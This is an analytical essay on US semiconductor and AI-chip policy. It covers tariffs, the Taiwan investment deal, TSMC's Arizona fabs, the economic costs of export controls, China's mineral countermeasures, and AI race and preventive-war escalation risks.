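Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* reports that Lutnick has said a broad tariff is coming, with exemptions for companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States. The government had not published a rate by late November 2026. Separate tariffs it proposed that month would exempt chips, servers and most chipmaking equipment, according to Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here’s what isn’t*. Exempting the equipment is sensible because TSMC has to import its lithography machines from the Netherlands, and taxing them would raise the cost of the fabs the government wants built in the United States.

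### The deal with Taiwan

The day after the January proclamation, the United States announced a trade and investment agreement with Taiwan. Taiwanese companies would invest $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan would provide another $250 billion in credit guarantees. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) calls the second sum "additional Taiwan investment", which overstates the commitment. A credit guarantee is a promise to repay a lender if the borrower can't, so it makes loans cheaper but doesn't ensure that anyone will borrow the money.

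In return, Taiwanese chipmakers get relief from future chip tariffs in proportion to what they build. While a fab is under construction, its owner can import 2.5 times the planned output duty-free. Once the fab is running, the allowance falls to 1.5 times its output. Suppose a company plans a fab that will make 100,000 wafers a year:

| Stage | American output | Duty-free imports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
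| Construction | 0 | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| Production | 100,000 | 150,000 | 250,000 |

At both stages, the company can supply the same amount duty-free, but by the second stage it makes 40 per cent of the total in the United States. To sell more, it has to build more or pay the tariff. Taiwan's government says the rate outside the quota will be at most 15 per cent and won't be added to other duties, according to 聯合新聞網's *半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款*.

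The deal offers companies relief from a tariff that the United States has not yet imposed, so it works only while they believe the threat. In July 2026 TSMC raised its planned investment in the United States by $100 billion, to $265 billion. The Commerce Department credited the deal. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, thanked the administration but said the investment was to support demand from American customers. The deal and customer demand probably both contributed, though demand had already led TSMC to speed up its second fab before the deal was signed.

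### What the Arizona plants make

TSMC plans 12 facilities in Phoenix. tradingcenter.it's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona* lists them as ten fabs and two packaging plants, and also lists a separate research centre. So far, only one of the fabs makes chips.

| Fab | Process | State of work | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 nm | Running | Since late 2024 |
| Second | 3 nm | Building finished, TSMC installing equipment | Second half of 2027 |
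| Third | 2 nm and its successor, A16 | Equipment due in September 2027 | By the end of the decade |
| Fourth | 2 nm and A16 | Site preparation by July 2026 | No date |
| Fifth | No specific process announced | Construction began in December 2026 | No date |

The dates come from *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (GeekRadar, 2026) and *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). Chen also reports that the first fab now contributes to profits. TSMC says the yield there is comparable to that of its Taiwanese fabs, which answers an early doubt about whether the company could reproduce its know-how in Arizona.

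TSMC's chip production in Arizona is well behind its production in Taiwan. The company began making 3-nanometre chips in volume in Taiwan at the end of 2022, nearly five years before it is due to do so in Phoenix. It started 2-nanometre production in Taiwan in the last quarter of 2025, according to The Tribune's *TSMC advances Arizona Fab 2 mass production to second half of 2027*. The lag matters for AI because the first Arizona fab can handle the 4-nanometre process used for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but their successors use 3 nanometres.

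TSMC doesn't publish the output of each fab. PolicyRisk's *TSMC Fab 21 Phase 2 (Arizona)* puts the first fab's at between 10,000 and 30,000 wafers a month and the second's target at 50,000, but these numbers are hard to verify. One rough check is possible. Apple says the first fab will make more than 100 million chips for its products in 2026. If they average 100 square millimetres, about 600 good ones might fit on a wafer:

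100,000,000 ÷ 600 ÷ 12 ≈ 14,000 wafers a month.

AMD also buys server processors from the fab, so a total of around 20,000 is believable.

Packaging is the weakest part of the Arizona plan. TSMC began early construction work on its first packaging plant there in 2026 and has not said which products the plant will handle. Amkor, an American packaging company, is building another in Peoria, near Phoenix, but has delayed its opening from 2027 to 2028. Until one of these plants can package AI chips in volume, processors made in Phoenix will have to be packaged in Asia before they can go into servers.

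### Intel, Samsung and Micron

The other large projects have fallen behind their first schedules, though not for the same reasons.

| Project | First date | Later date | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, Ohio | 2026 | 2030 | Too few customers |
| Samsung, Texas | 2024 | 2025, then 2026 | Waiting for federal money, too few customers |
| Micron, New York | 2028 | Third quarter of 2030 | Labour, supplies and environmental review |

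Intel has made more progress in Arizona, where it began volume production on its 18A process, a rival to TSMC's 2-nanometre technology, at the end of 2025. This is the most advanced process in American fabs. But Nvidia can't simply send its designs there, because each process has its own circuit layout rules, and moving a large design from one to another can take years. The prospects of Samsung's Texas plant improved in July 2025, when Samsung signed a $16.5 billion contract to make AI chips for Tesla there.

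Micron matters most for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Its first new fab in Idaho should begin producing memory in 2027, three years before its New York fab. SK Hynix has up to $958 million in federal grants and loans for a plant in Indiana that will package HBM from Korean wafers. Even if both projects open on time, most of the HBM used with Nvidia's processors will come from Asia for the rest of the decade.

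### The extra cost, worked through to one chip

Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, said in 2022 that making chips in the United States cost 50 per cent more than in Taiwan. In 2020, Boston Consulting Group and SIA had estimated that building and running an American fab for ten years cost 25 to 30 per cent more. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in July 2025 that her company would pay between 5 and 20 per cent more for chips from Arizona. The research firm TechInsights put the extra cost of processing a wafer there at less than 10 per cent.

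These estimates measure different things. Chang based his on a small, old plant that TSMC owned in the north-western United States. The Boston Consulting Group study included construction and Asian government subsidies. The subsidies accounted for 40 to 70 per cent of the gap, much of which an American tax credit now offsets. Su was talking about prices, which depend partly on how much of its costs TSMC chooses to pass on. TechInsights looked at a fab already in operation. At that stage, equipment accounts for most of the cost of a wafer and is about equally expensive everywhere, while labour accounts for only about 2 per cent, so higher American wages make little difference.

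For an AI chip, it hardly matters who is right. In 2020 Saif Khan and Alexander Mann of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated that a 5-nanometre wafer cost about $17,000. The H100 uses a version of that process, and a wafer holds about sixty of them. If 50 are good enough to sell, the silicon for each costs

$17,000 ÷ 50 = $340.

An H100 has typically sold for something like $30,000.

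| American premium | Extra cost per wafer | Extra cost per H100 | Share of a $30,000 price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | $1,700 | $34 | 0.1 per cent |
| 30 per cent | $5,100 | $102 | 0.3 per cent |
| 50 per cent | $8,500 | $170 | 0.6 per cent |

Aschenbrenner estimated that the processor, memory and packaging together cost less than 20 per cent of the price of an Nvidia chip. If all three cost 30 per cent more, the increase would be at most 6 per cent of the chip's price, or $1,800, which Nvidia or its customers could afford.

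For a chipmaker the premium is more serious, because it applies to every wafer. At 20,000 wafers a month, an extra $5,100 each comes to

20,000 × 12 × $5,100 ≈ $1.2 billion a year.

That overstates TSMC's extra costs, since $17,000 is a selling price that includes a large profit. But it shows why the company wanted a subsidy or a promise from customers to pay more. Buyers of phone chips have much more reason to care about the extra cost of making chips in the United States than buyers of AI chips do, because a phone processor sells for a small fraction of the price of an H100.

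### Time, workers and suppliers

Opening the second fab a year late would do far more damage. If it can really make 50,000 wafers a month, the delay would mean 600,000 fewer wafers, enough for about 30 million processors the size of the H100.

Some of the delays came from a shortage of people who know how to install equipment in a fab. TSMC gave that reason in July 2023 when it postponed its first Arizona fab. The state's building unions then opposed its attempt to bring workers from Taiwan. In December the two sides agreed that TSMC would support local training and the unions would accept some foreign specialists. SIA projected that 67,000, or 58 per cent, of the new American chip jobs created between 2023 and 2030 would go unfilled. The federal awards include $293 million for training, less than 1 per cent of the total.

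TSMC has become faster with practice. Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026), citing a Taiwanese newspaper, reports that the company has cut the time to build a fab abroad from about six quarters to four or five. Suppliers are following, including the Taiwanese company GlobalWafers, which can make about 300,000 blank wafers a month in the first phase of its Texas plant and has signed a ten-year contract with Micron. This is an argument for building many fabs in one place, as TSMC is doing, instead of spreading them across every state.

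### How much capacity is enough

In 2021 Boston Consulting Group and SIA estimated that full self-sufficiency would take at least $1 trillion of extra investment and raise chip prices by 35 to 65 per cent. The estimate assumes that each major region of the world builds its own complete supply chain, though people often quote it as the cost to the United States alone. It is also based on demand in 2019. World chip sales were 79 per cent higher in March 2026 than a year earlier, so the total would now be much larger. Fabs alone would not make the United States self-sufficient while it depended on Dutch lithography machines and Japanese chemicals.

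TSMC's plan falls well short of that. Arizona will have about 30 per cent of the company's capacity at 2 nanometres and beyond when the announced fabs are complete, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona*. Hartware gives 2030 as the completion date, which looks optimistic because several of the fabs have no production date. American data centres have been receiving 72 per cent of the world's AI compute, so they would still rely on Taiwan in normal times.

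In an emergency, the United States could get by with much less if it put AI first. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, and most of its current chips contain two pieces of silicon about as large as an H100. At 50 good pieces per wafer, Nvidia needs

5,900,000 × 2 ÷ 50 ÷ 12 ≈ 20,000 wafers a month.

That is roughly what the first Arizona fab may already make. The government could let such a fab serve Apple and AMD in peacetime and redirect its output in a crisis. It couldn't keep the fab idle in reserve, because workers would lose their skills if production stopped. The processors would be a generation behind, and switching would take months. They would also be useless without packaging and HBM. If the aim is to protect the American lead in AI, additional federal money would probably do more good in a packaging or memory plant than in another logic fab.

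Sullivan prefers to spread production among allies and argues that the goal should be diversification rather than self-sufficiency. Complete resilience is out of reach, in Sullivan's view, but having fewer weak points still leaves an opponent with less to threaten. TSMC is already building in Japan and Germany, and the Congressional Research Service describes its second fab at Kumamoto, in Japan, as leading-edge. Allies can share the cost and already have many of the suppliers. But Japan and South Korea are close enough to Taiwan that a war there could interrupt their exports too, and a fab in Germany is safer but makes older chips. Some Taiwanese also fear that the more production TSMC moves abroad, the less reason Washington will have to defend them.

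Diversification also has to include current and older kinds of chips. Most weapons use them, but only 10 per cent of the CHIPS awards went to them, and the Congressional Research Service reports that TSMC and other large manufacturers plan to make fewer of them. A country could secure its supply of AI processors and still run short of chips for its missiles.

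## What the restrictions cost the economy

Fab subsidies appear in the federal budget, but most of the cost of export controls doesn't, because companies bear it. They lose sales to China, may have less money for research, and have to pay people to check where their products end up. If the controls help to split world trade into rival blocs, countries that have nothing to do with chips will bear costs too. Adding all these costs together counts some money twice, because some of the lost sales would have paid for the research.

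### What happens when Washington blacklists a customer

The best evidence on lost sales comes from *Securing Technological Leadership*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study by Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024). The study used the different dates on which BIS added Chinese organisations to the Entity List and two similar lists. After each addition, it compared the organisation's American suppliers with other American exporters to China of similar size in the same industry.

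One study examined the share prices of 156 suppliers across 250 listings between 2010 and 2022. Within 20 days, the suppliers' shares had fallen 2.5 per cent further than a standard model of market movements predicted. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and the whole group lost about $130 billion.

Over the next three years, the suppliers earned 8.6 per cent less revenue and employed 6.6 per cent fewer people than comparable exporters. Banks lent them less and charged them more, but the suppliers did not significantly reduce capital investment. They did not find replacement customers in the United States or allied countries.

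The Chinese companies adjusted better. They began buying from new Chinese suppliers, and non-American companies that already sold to them earned more, especially those from U.S. allies. The embargo on the Soviet Union had the same weakness wherever several countries sold substitutes.

The $130 billion is the sum of one-time falls in the companies' market value over a dozen years, so it can't be compared with a year's sales. Investors may also have been worried about later controls or Chinese retaliation. The share-price data end in 2022, so they mostly predate the rules that apply to all of China. A company with a long queue of other customers, as Nvidia has had, may lose much less than the average supplier in the study.

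### What Nvidia loses in China

In August 2025 Jensen Huang estimated that China would be worth about $50 billion to Nvidia that year if the company could sell competitive chips there. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to July 2026 was $96.2 billion, so the Chinese market would be

50 ÷ (96.2 × 4) ≈ 0.13,

or 13 per cent of its annual revenue at that rate. Huang also expected the Chinese market to grow by about half each year. That would make it worth $75 billion in 2026, or nearly a fifth of Nvidia's revenue. He was lobbying for permission to sell in China, so he had a reason to choose a large number.

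Even if Huang was right about the market, 13 per cent overstates the loss while chips are scarce. Nvidia can sell only as many chips as its suppliers can make and package. If an American cloud company buys the chips that a Chinese company can't, Nvidia loses only the difference in price. If the Chinese company would have paid 5 per cent more, the loss on $50 billion of chips is about $2.5 billion, less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. In the year to July 2026, Nvidia's quarterly revenue more than doubled from $46.7 billion, although it had little official business in China.

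The H20 was an exception because Nvidia had designed it for China and other customers had little interest in it. When Washington began requiring a licence for it, Nvidia had to write off stock and purchase commitments, a charge the company put at $4.5 billion. Jin and colleagues cite this charge as evidence of the disruption. Sudden rule changes are therefore more expensive for companies than rules they can plan around, but advance warning gives Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

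In the long run, 13 per cent could be too low, because sales in China could strengthen Huawei and help it compete with Nvidia in other countries. If Huawei eventually took 5 per cent of Nvidia's current sales elsewhere, Nvidia would lose another $19 billion a year, and its total loss would rise to 18 per cent of revenue. But Beijing has also kept Nvidia's chips out, so the American controls aren't responsible for the whole loss.

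### Toolmakers and allied companies

Early estimates of lost sales can be wrong even when a company makes them in good faith. In October 2022, the American chip-equipment maker Lam Research warned that the new controls would reduce its 2023 revenue by $2 billion to $2.5 billion. It did lose orders from advanced Chinese fabs, but other Chinese fabs rushed to buy the tools for making older chips that Washington still allowed Lam to sell. In the quarter to September 2023, China accounted for 48 per cent of Lam's revenue.

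Lam may have received orders during that rush that would otherwise have come later. The rush also gave Chinese fabs time to test domestic replacements. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that local toolmakers are gaining market share, helped by public investment, procurement rules and customers' fear of being cut off. When a Chinese fab replaces a foreign toolmaker, that company also loses years of maintenance work and what its engineers would have learned there.

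CSIS's *Designing Out U.S. Technology* goes further. It accepts that the controls have held China back in the short term, but suggests that within a few years their costs to American industry may harm American security more than the controls help it. That is possible for products China can learn to make quickly, such as advanced packaging, the paper's subject. It is less convincing for EUV machines, because no Chinese supplier is ready to replace ASML.

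Allied companies gain when Washington restricts only American companies, but lose when their own governments adopt controls too. ASML sold deep-ultraviolet machines to China for years after the American restrictions began, but it now has much to lose from the MATCH Act. A study whose data end before the allies adopt their own controls will therefore overstate how much the policy hurts American companies and helps their foreign competitors.

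### Does less revenue mean less research?

American chip companies spent 17.7 per cent of their revenue on research and development in 2024. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, uses that percentage to convert lost sales into lost research. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) starts with the $76.7 billion that American chip companies earned in China in 2024. If they lost all of it, their research spending would fall by

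$76.7 billion × 0.177 ≈ $13.6 billion,

or about 24 per cent. The same method gives smaller losses in milder scenarios:

| American companies' lost share of Chinese revenue | Lost sales | Lost research | Sales gained by companies from China | Sales gained by companies from the EU, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | $76.7 billion | $13.6 billion | $9.1 billion | $62.3 billion |
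| 50 per cent | $38.4 billion | $6.8 billion | $4.5 billion | $31.2 billion |
| 25 per cent | $19.2 billion | $3.4 billion | $2.3 billion | $15.5 billion |
| 10 per cent | $7.7 billion | $1.4 billion | $0.9 billion | $6.2 billion |

ITIF presents the top row as a hypothetical, though people sometimes quote it as the cost of American policy. The existing controls don't cover most ordinary chips. ITIF also assumes that Washington doesn't use the foreign direct product rule, so companies in other countries can replace American ones. Washington does use the rule for advanced AI chips, so allied companies couldn't gain nearly as much as the last column shows.

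ITIF estimates that a full break would eliminate more than 80,000 jobs in the chip industry and almost 500,000 elsewhere. The estimate assumes that employment falls in proportion to revenue, and it doesn't subtract the new jobs that laid-off workers would find.

ITIF's *Our Supporters* page lists Nvidia, Intel, Qualcomm, Texas Instruments, Samsung, TSMC and the Semiconductor Industry Association among its funders. Most of them would benefit from looser controls, but the list also includes Anthropic, whose chief executive wants no chips sold to China. ITIF publishes its method, so readers can change the assumptions. It also cites a Boston Consulting Group estimate that a complete break with China would cut American chip companies' research spending by $12 billion, or 30 per cent. Boston Consulting Group has produced other chip studies with the Semiconductor Industry Association.

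Companies' actual behavior looks very different. For CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, Andreas Schumacher read the earnings calls of 30 large American and allied chip companies to find out which ones the controls had affected. He then compared their research spending in the two years before and after each set of restrictions.

After Washington put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, affected and unaffected companies both raised research spending by about 30 per cent. After the October 2022 controls, affected companies raised theirs by 68 per cent and unaffected companies by 27 per cent. Schumacher found no executives who told investors that the 2019 restrictions had reduced innovation.

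The controls didn't cause that 68 per cent increase. Schumacher's likely explanation is that they targeted chips for AI data centres, and the companies that made those chips were enjoying the biggest boom in the industry. His sample also consists of the companies in a leading chip index in September 2024, near the end of the period, so it leaves out any company that had done badly enough to drop out.

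ITIF assumes that every lost dollar of sales cuts research spending by 17.7 cents, which is too simple for companies that are short of chips rather than customers. Schumacher's results can't show how much these companies would have spent on research if they had also been free to sell to China. If the AI boom ended, the lost Chinese revenue would matter much more, because Nvidia and its suppliers could no longer sell the same products to other buyers.

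### Licences, paperwork and caution

To comply with the rules, companies also have to spend money on lawyers and software to screen customers, and on applying for licences and keeping records. These costs are particularly hard on small exporters, because a company that sells ten machines a year needs much of the same expertise as one that sells a thousand.

Waiting for an export license can cost companies more than the paperwork. In *Export Controls*, a Congressional Research Service report, Elwell (2000) found that applications often took several months, which helped foreign competitors that didn't face the same delay. AI chips also become more outdated during the wait. If a $1 billion shipment loses a quarter of its value in a year, a one-month delay costs about $21 million.

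The New York Fed study shows that compliance also cost American suppliers trade that the government hadn't prohibited. After BIS listed one Chinese customer, its American suppliers ended relationships with other Chinese customers 50 to 75 per cent more often than comparable exporters did, and formed at least 60 per cent fewer new ones. Crosignani and colleagues think the suppliers feared that these other customers would pass goods on to the listed company or be listed next.

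The November 2026 rule on rented computing will probably add to this caution, since some chip suppliers may find it easier to turn a data centre away than to check its customers.

### If trade splits into blocs

The largest estimates come from models of a world divided into rival trading blocs. In *Geoeconomic Fragmentation and the Future of Multilateralism* (2023), IMF economists put the long-run cost of restricting trade between blocs at 0.2 to almost 7 per cent of world output. If the blocs also decoupled their technology, some countries could lose up to 12 per cent of their output. *Sizing Up the Effects of Technological Decoupling* (2021), an earlier IMF working paper, estimated that technological decoupling alone would cost many economies around 5 per cent of output.

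These models raise the cost of trade between blocs and then calculate how countries would produce and buy things instead. Factories lose cheap suppliers, and workers move into industries where they are less productive. In some models, knowledge also spreads more slowly. In a 2022 World Trade Organization working paper, Carlos Góes and Eddy Bekkers assumed that companies learn partly from the goods they import. They found that losses could reach 12 per cent in some regions, and that poorer regions would lose most because they would learn less from richer ones.

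These estimates measure the losses from countries splitting into trade blocs, not the cost of chip controls. The losses depend on how the blocs form, how many goods they stop trading and whether neutral countries can still trade with both. The whole chip industry sold $631 billion of products in 2024, about 0.6 per cent of world output, so restricting a small part of it can't directly cause a 7 per cent loss.

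The models are more useful for thinking about a small change in a large risk. World output is about $110 trillion a year. If the controls made the worst outcome one percentage point more likely, the expected cost would be

0.01 × 0.07 × $110 trillion = $77 billion a year.

By coincidence, that equals ITIF's estimate of the sales American companies would lose in a complete break with China. Most of that expected cost would fall outside the United States, and nobody knows whether the controls change the probability by one percentage point, a tenth of a point or not at all. But leaving out this cost because it is uncertain amounts to assuming that it is zero.

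### What China pays

Chinese companies pay more for computing and get less of it. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China. If companies paid the black-market premium of 50 to 100 per cent on all of them, over an ordinary price of $30,000 each, the extra cost would be between $10 billion and $20 billion. The true amount is probably lower, because newer chips provide the same processing for less money.

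A larger loss is the computing power that Chinese companies never get, which doesn't appear in any company's accounts. Engineers spend time making models run on Huawei's chips instead of improving the models, and the state pays to reproduce equipment that foreign companies already sell. Some of that money will produce useful inventions, such as cheaper methods of training AI.

An American official and an economist measuring the world's welfare could agree on every estimate of the controls' effects and still disagree about whether the policy is worthwhile. The official may count China's losses as a benefit, since the controls are meant to slow China down, while the economist would count them as a cost, including the loss of medicines or better software that Chinese companies might have developed with more computing power.

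### The Cold War estimate

US policymakers have argued about these costs before. In 1987 a National Academies panel estimated that the United States had lost $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985 because of export controls aimed at the Soviet bloc. The loss came to $17.1 billion with knock-on effects included. The consultant Finan produced the estimate for the panel. The Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds* reported that the panel included a former defence secretary, Melvin Laird, and was chaired by a former Air Force chief of staff, so it was unlikely to be hostile to the military.

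Cold War export controls directly cost the United States about 0.2 per cent of its output. The National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest* attributed the harm mainly to competition between Western countries. American companies faced stricter rules than their foreign rivals, so they could lose business even when no Soviet buyer was involved. The report recommended bringing American controls into line with those of the NATO allies.

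The Pentagon rejected these conclusions. Stephen Bryen, the official in charge of trade security, called the controls "a very effective program", according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Curbs Backed* (1987). The Heritage Foundation's *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest*, which supports the controls, cites a 1985 Pentagon estimate that Soviet acquisitions of Western technology were costing Western defence budgets $20 billion to $50 billion a year.

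Subtracting the panel's $9.3 billion from the Pentagon's $20 billion does not show that the controls succeeded. The Pentagon's figure measured the damage from technology that the Soviets obtained despite the controls. The benefit of the controls was the additional damage they prevented, which nobody had measured. The Pentagon's figure also covered all Western defence budgets, while the panel counted only American losses.

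### What a fair test would need

A fair test would count the country's loss, which is usually smaller than its exporters' loss because engineers and factories that can't serve China can make something else, though it may be less valuable. Elwell reviewed studies of other trade policies and guessed that the national loss from export controls would be between 5 and 35 per cent of the lost sales, with 10 to 15 per cent most likely. Applying the more likely range to ITIF's $77 billion gives a national loss of about $8 billion to $12 billion a year for a complete break. This excludes any permanent slowdown in innovation, which Elwell considered much less certain but potentially many times larger.

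The test would also have to compare what happened under the controls with what would have happened without them. Beijing's push for self-sufficiency began before the controls, and in 2023 the Chinese government banned Micron's chips from critical infrastructure, so American companies would probably have lost some Chinese sales anyway. Blaming the controls for all of the decline in those sales exaggerates their cost, just as crediting them with China's entire shortage of computing power exaggerates their benefit.

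Then someone has to put a value on the lead. In the Cold War, the Pentagon could at least estimate the price of a weapon that would offset a Soviet improvement. AI has no obvious equivalent. A nine-month lead might be worth little if both countries end up with similar systems and use them peacefully, but an enormous amount if the leader used the time to prevent an attack or make a dangerous system safe. The lead's average value across these outcomes depends almost entirely on how likely the extreme ones are, and there are no past cases from which to estimate that.

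One way around the problem is to ask how much the controls would have to achieve to pay for themselves. Suppose they cost the United States $10 billion a year, and a longer lead could help prevent a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. The controls would break even if they reduced the chance of that disaster by

$10 billion ÷ $10 trillion = 0.001,

or a tenth of a percentage point each year. That seems a modest requirement, and it explains why supporters are rarely impressed by lists of lost sales. But no study could detect such a small change in probability. If the controls also made an equally costly war a tenth of a percentage point more likely, they would no longer be worth the money.

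## How containment could escalate

Governments rarely go to war over components. To make a war even a tenth of a percentage point more likely, chip controls would have to set off something else, such as a spreading trade war, a misjudged military build-up or a crisis over Taiwan.

### Minerals for chips

China's most obvious response to a chip restriction is to withhold minerals. Gallium goes into radar and power chips, germanium into infrared lenses, and antimony into ammunition. Manufacturers need rare earths, a group of 17 metals, for the strong magnets in electric motors, missiles and chipmaking machines. In 2025 China produced 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium and 36 per cent of its mined antimony, according to US Geological Survey estimates quoted in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

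| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Restricts high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools | Bans sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States |
| April 2025 | Announces tariffs on most of the world | Requires licences for seven rare earths |
| September–October 2025 | Extends the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones | Widens the rare-earth controls, and adds battery technology and industrial diamonds |
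| November 2025 | Suspends the ownership rule and cuts some tariffs | Suspends the October controls and the mineral ban for a year |
| November 2026 | Restricts rented computing | Threatens countermeasures but extends the suspensions into January 2027 |

The December 2024 exchange was plainly about chips, since Beijing announced its ban the day after Washington announced its new rules. Tariffs did more than chip restrictions to cause the 2025 confrontation.

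In October 2025 China also issued export rules modelled on America's foreign direct product rule. They covered some magnets and other rare-earth goods that foreign companies made outside China. A manufacturer would have needed Beijing's permission to export these goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value. President Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. At the end of the month he met Xi in Busan, South Korea, and they agreed a truce.

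The November 2026 rule on rented computing tested that truce. A week before it came out, China had extended its pause on the October controls to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The rule angered Beijing partly because it extends to other countries. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) notes that BIS may consider import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

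Beijing could then have retaliated by letting the suspension of its ban on critical mineral exports lapse on 27 November, but it extended the suspension by two months. Even under the suspension, exporters need licences and can't sell to American military users, as Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund points out in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

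The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* attributes this restraint partly to Xi's desire for stable relations before a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, says Beijing is waiting to see what Washington decides. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University thinks China is keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce while retaining "a re-escalation switch". The next test may have little to do with AI, since Washington announced plans on 25 November for a 20 per cent tariff on China over excess manufacturing capacity, and the truce expires on 10 January.

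China's mineral controls have the same weaknesses as American chip controls. After the 2024 ban, antimony kept reaching American buyers through Thailand and Mexico. Each restriction also gives other countries a reason to open mines and refineries, though these take years to build. Beijing therefore has good reason to threaten more often than it acts. Mineral controls are the most likely kind of escalation because they have already been used, but two rounds ended in negotiation. The more serious effect is that both governments are gradually learning to do without each other's goods, so each will have less to lose in a worse crisis.

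### When precautions look like a bid for dominance

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and provoke a response. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and when states cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI makes telling them apart very hard, because a data centre can run hospital software one day and train a hacking system the next while looking the same in satellite images.

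The papers in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) disagree about whether faster AI development raises or lowers the risk of escalation. RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned them. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger lies in a long, murky period before AGI (AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work), when governments would have to guess at each other's abilities and intentions. She would shorten this period by moving faster and more openly. She also hopes AGI could help rivals forecast how a crisis would unfold, so that fewer crises start from a misreading.

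Kreps assumes that governments can see each other's test results and roughly how much computing each side uses. Containment makes that less likely. Chinese companies have a strong incentive to hide chips they smuggled or rented through intermediaries, and Aschenbrenner wants American labs to lock down their research.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks speed itself is the problem, because competitors cut corners on safety. He notes that companies once held back models for months of testing, whereas outside testers now often get days or weeks. The published policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed for weaker safeguards if competitors weakened theirs. This is good evidence that competition erodes safety work, but most of it concerns competition among American companies, which would probably continue even if China had no AI industry.

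A simple model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), shows how a rivalry between countries could add to the problem. Let s be the chance that the leader's AI is safe. The leader is ahead by Δ, so a follower can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning safely is worth 1 to the follower, and a catastrophe is worth 0. If the leader wins safely, the follower gets 1 − e, where e measures how much it minds losing. The follower will cut corners to get ahead if

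s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which means s > Δ ÷ e.

The leader therefore can't choose a safety level above Δ ÷ e without risking losing the race. If Δ is 0.2 and e is 0.4, its AI has a 50 per cent chance of being safe. Chip controls that double the lead to 0.4 would make it completely safe, provided the follower's attitude stays the same. But if the controls also convince the follower that losing would be twice as bad, e rises to 0.8 and the chance is still 50 per cent.

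The model leaves out almost everything about real governments, but it captures the disagreement between supporters of containment, who point to the larger lead, and critics, who point to the greater fear of losing. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that more information about rivals can increase the danger, because a follower who knows the race is close also knows that cutting corners could win it. This finding counts against Kreps's expectation that openness will calm the race.

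It also matters whether China is racing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, conclude that China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) takes a similar but more guarded view, finding that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the goal that it is in Silicon Valley. If that is right, an American sprint could turn China into the rival it was meant to beat. The counterargument is that China's intentions can change faster than America can build data centres, so Washington has to prepare for what China could do.

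The speed of AI creates a more immediate danger once armies use it. Brundage describes a "flash war", named after the stock market's flash crash of 2010, in which automated systems respond to one another faster than leaders can intervene. Rendall and colleagues worry that a country losing ground might let AI help decide on nuclear launches, much as the Soviet Union partly automated its launch system. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons. Their agreement doesn't cover drones or cyberattacks, which would be more likely to start a flash war.

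### Striking before it is too late

Advanced AI could tempt a state to launch a preventive attack, because the state might expect to be much weaker in a few years and unable to recover. Unlike a pre-emptive attack, which responds to an attack that seems imminent, a preventive attack responds to a shift in power that has not happened yet.

Such a war would be wasteful for both sides, but they might still fail to make a deal to avoid it. The political scientist James Fearon gave an influential explanation in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Sometimes there is a deal both sides would prefer to fighting, but they face a commitment problem, meaning that one side can't credibly promise to keep the deal.

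Suppose two countries, A and B, are in dispute over something worth 100. A would have a 50 per cent chance of winning a war today, and the war would cost each side 15, so A can expect

50 − 15 = 35

from fighting. B expects an AI breakthrough next year that will cut A's chance to 20 per cent. A could then expect only 20 − 15 = 5 from a war, and B would have no reason to offer it more. B would gladly promise A 40 today, since B also expects only 35 from fighting and would keep 60 under the deal. But A knows that B could break the promise next year. Unless B can immediately hand over something worth at least 30 that it can't take back, A does better by attacking.

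Nuclear weapons change the result. If a war would do 60 units of damage to each side, A can expect 50 − 60 = −10 from attacking, which is worse than giving up the whole prize peacefully.

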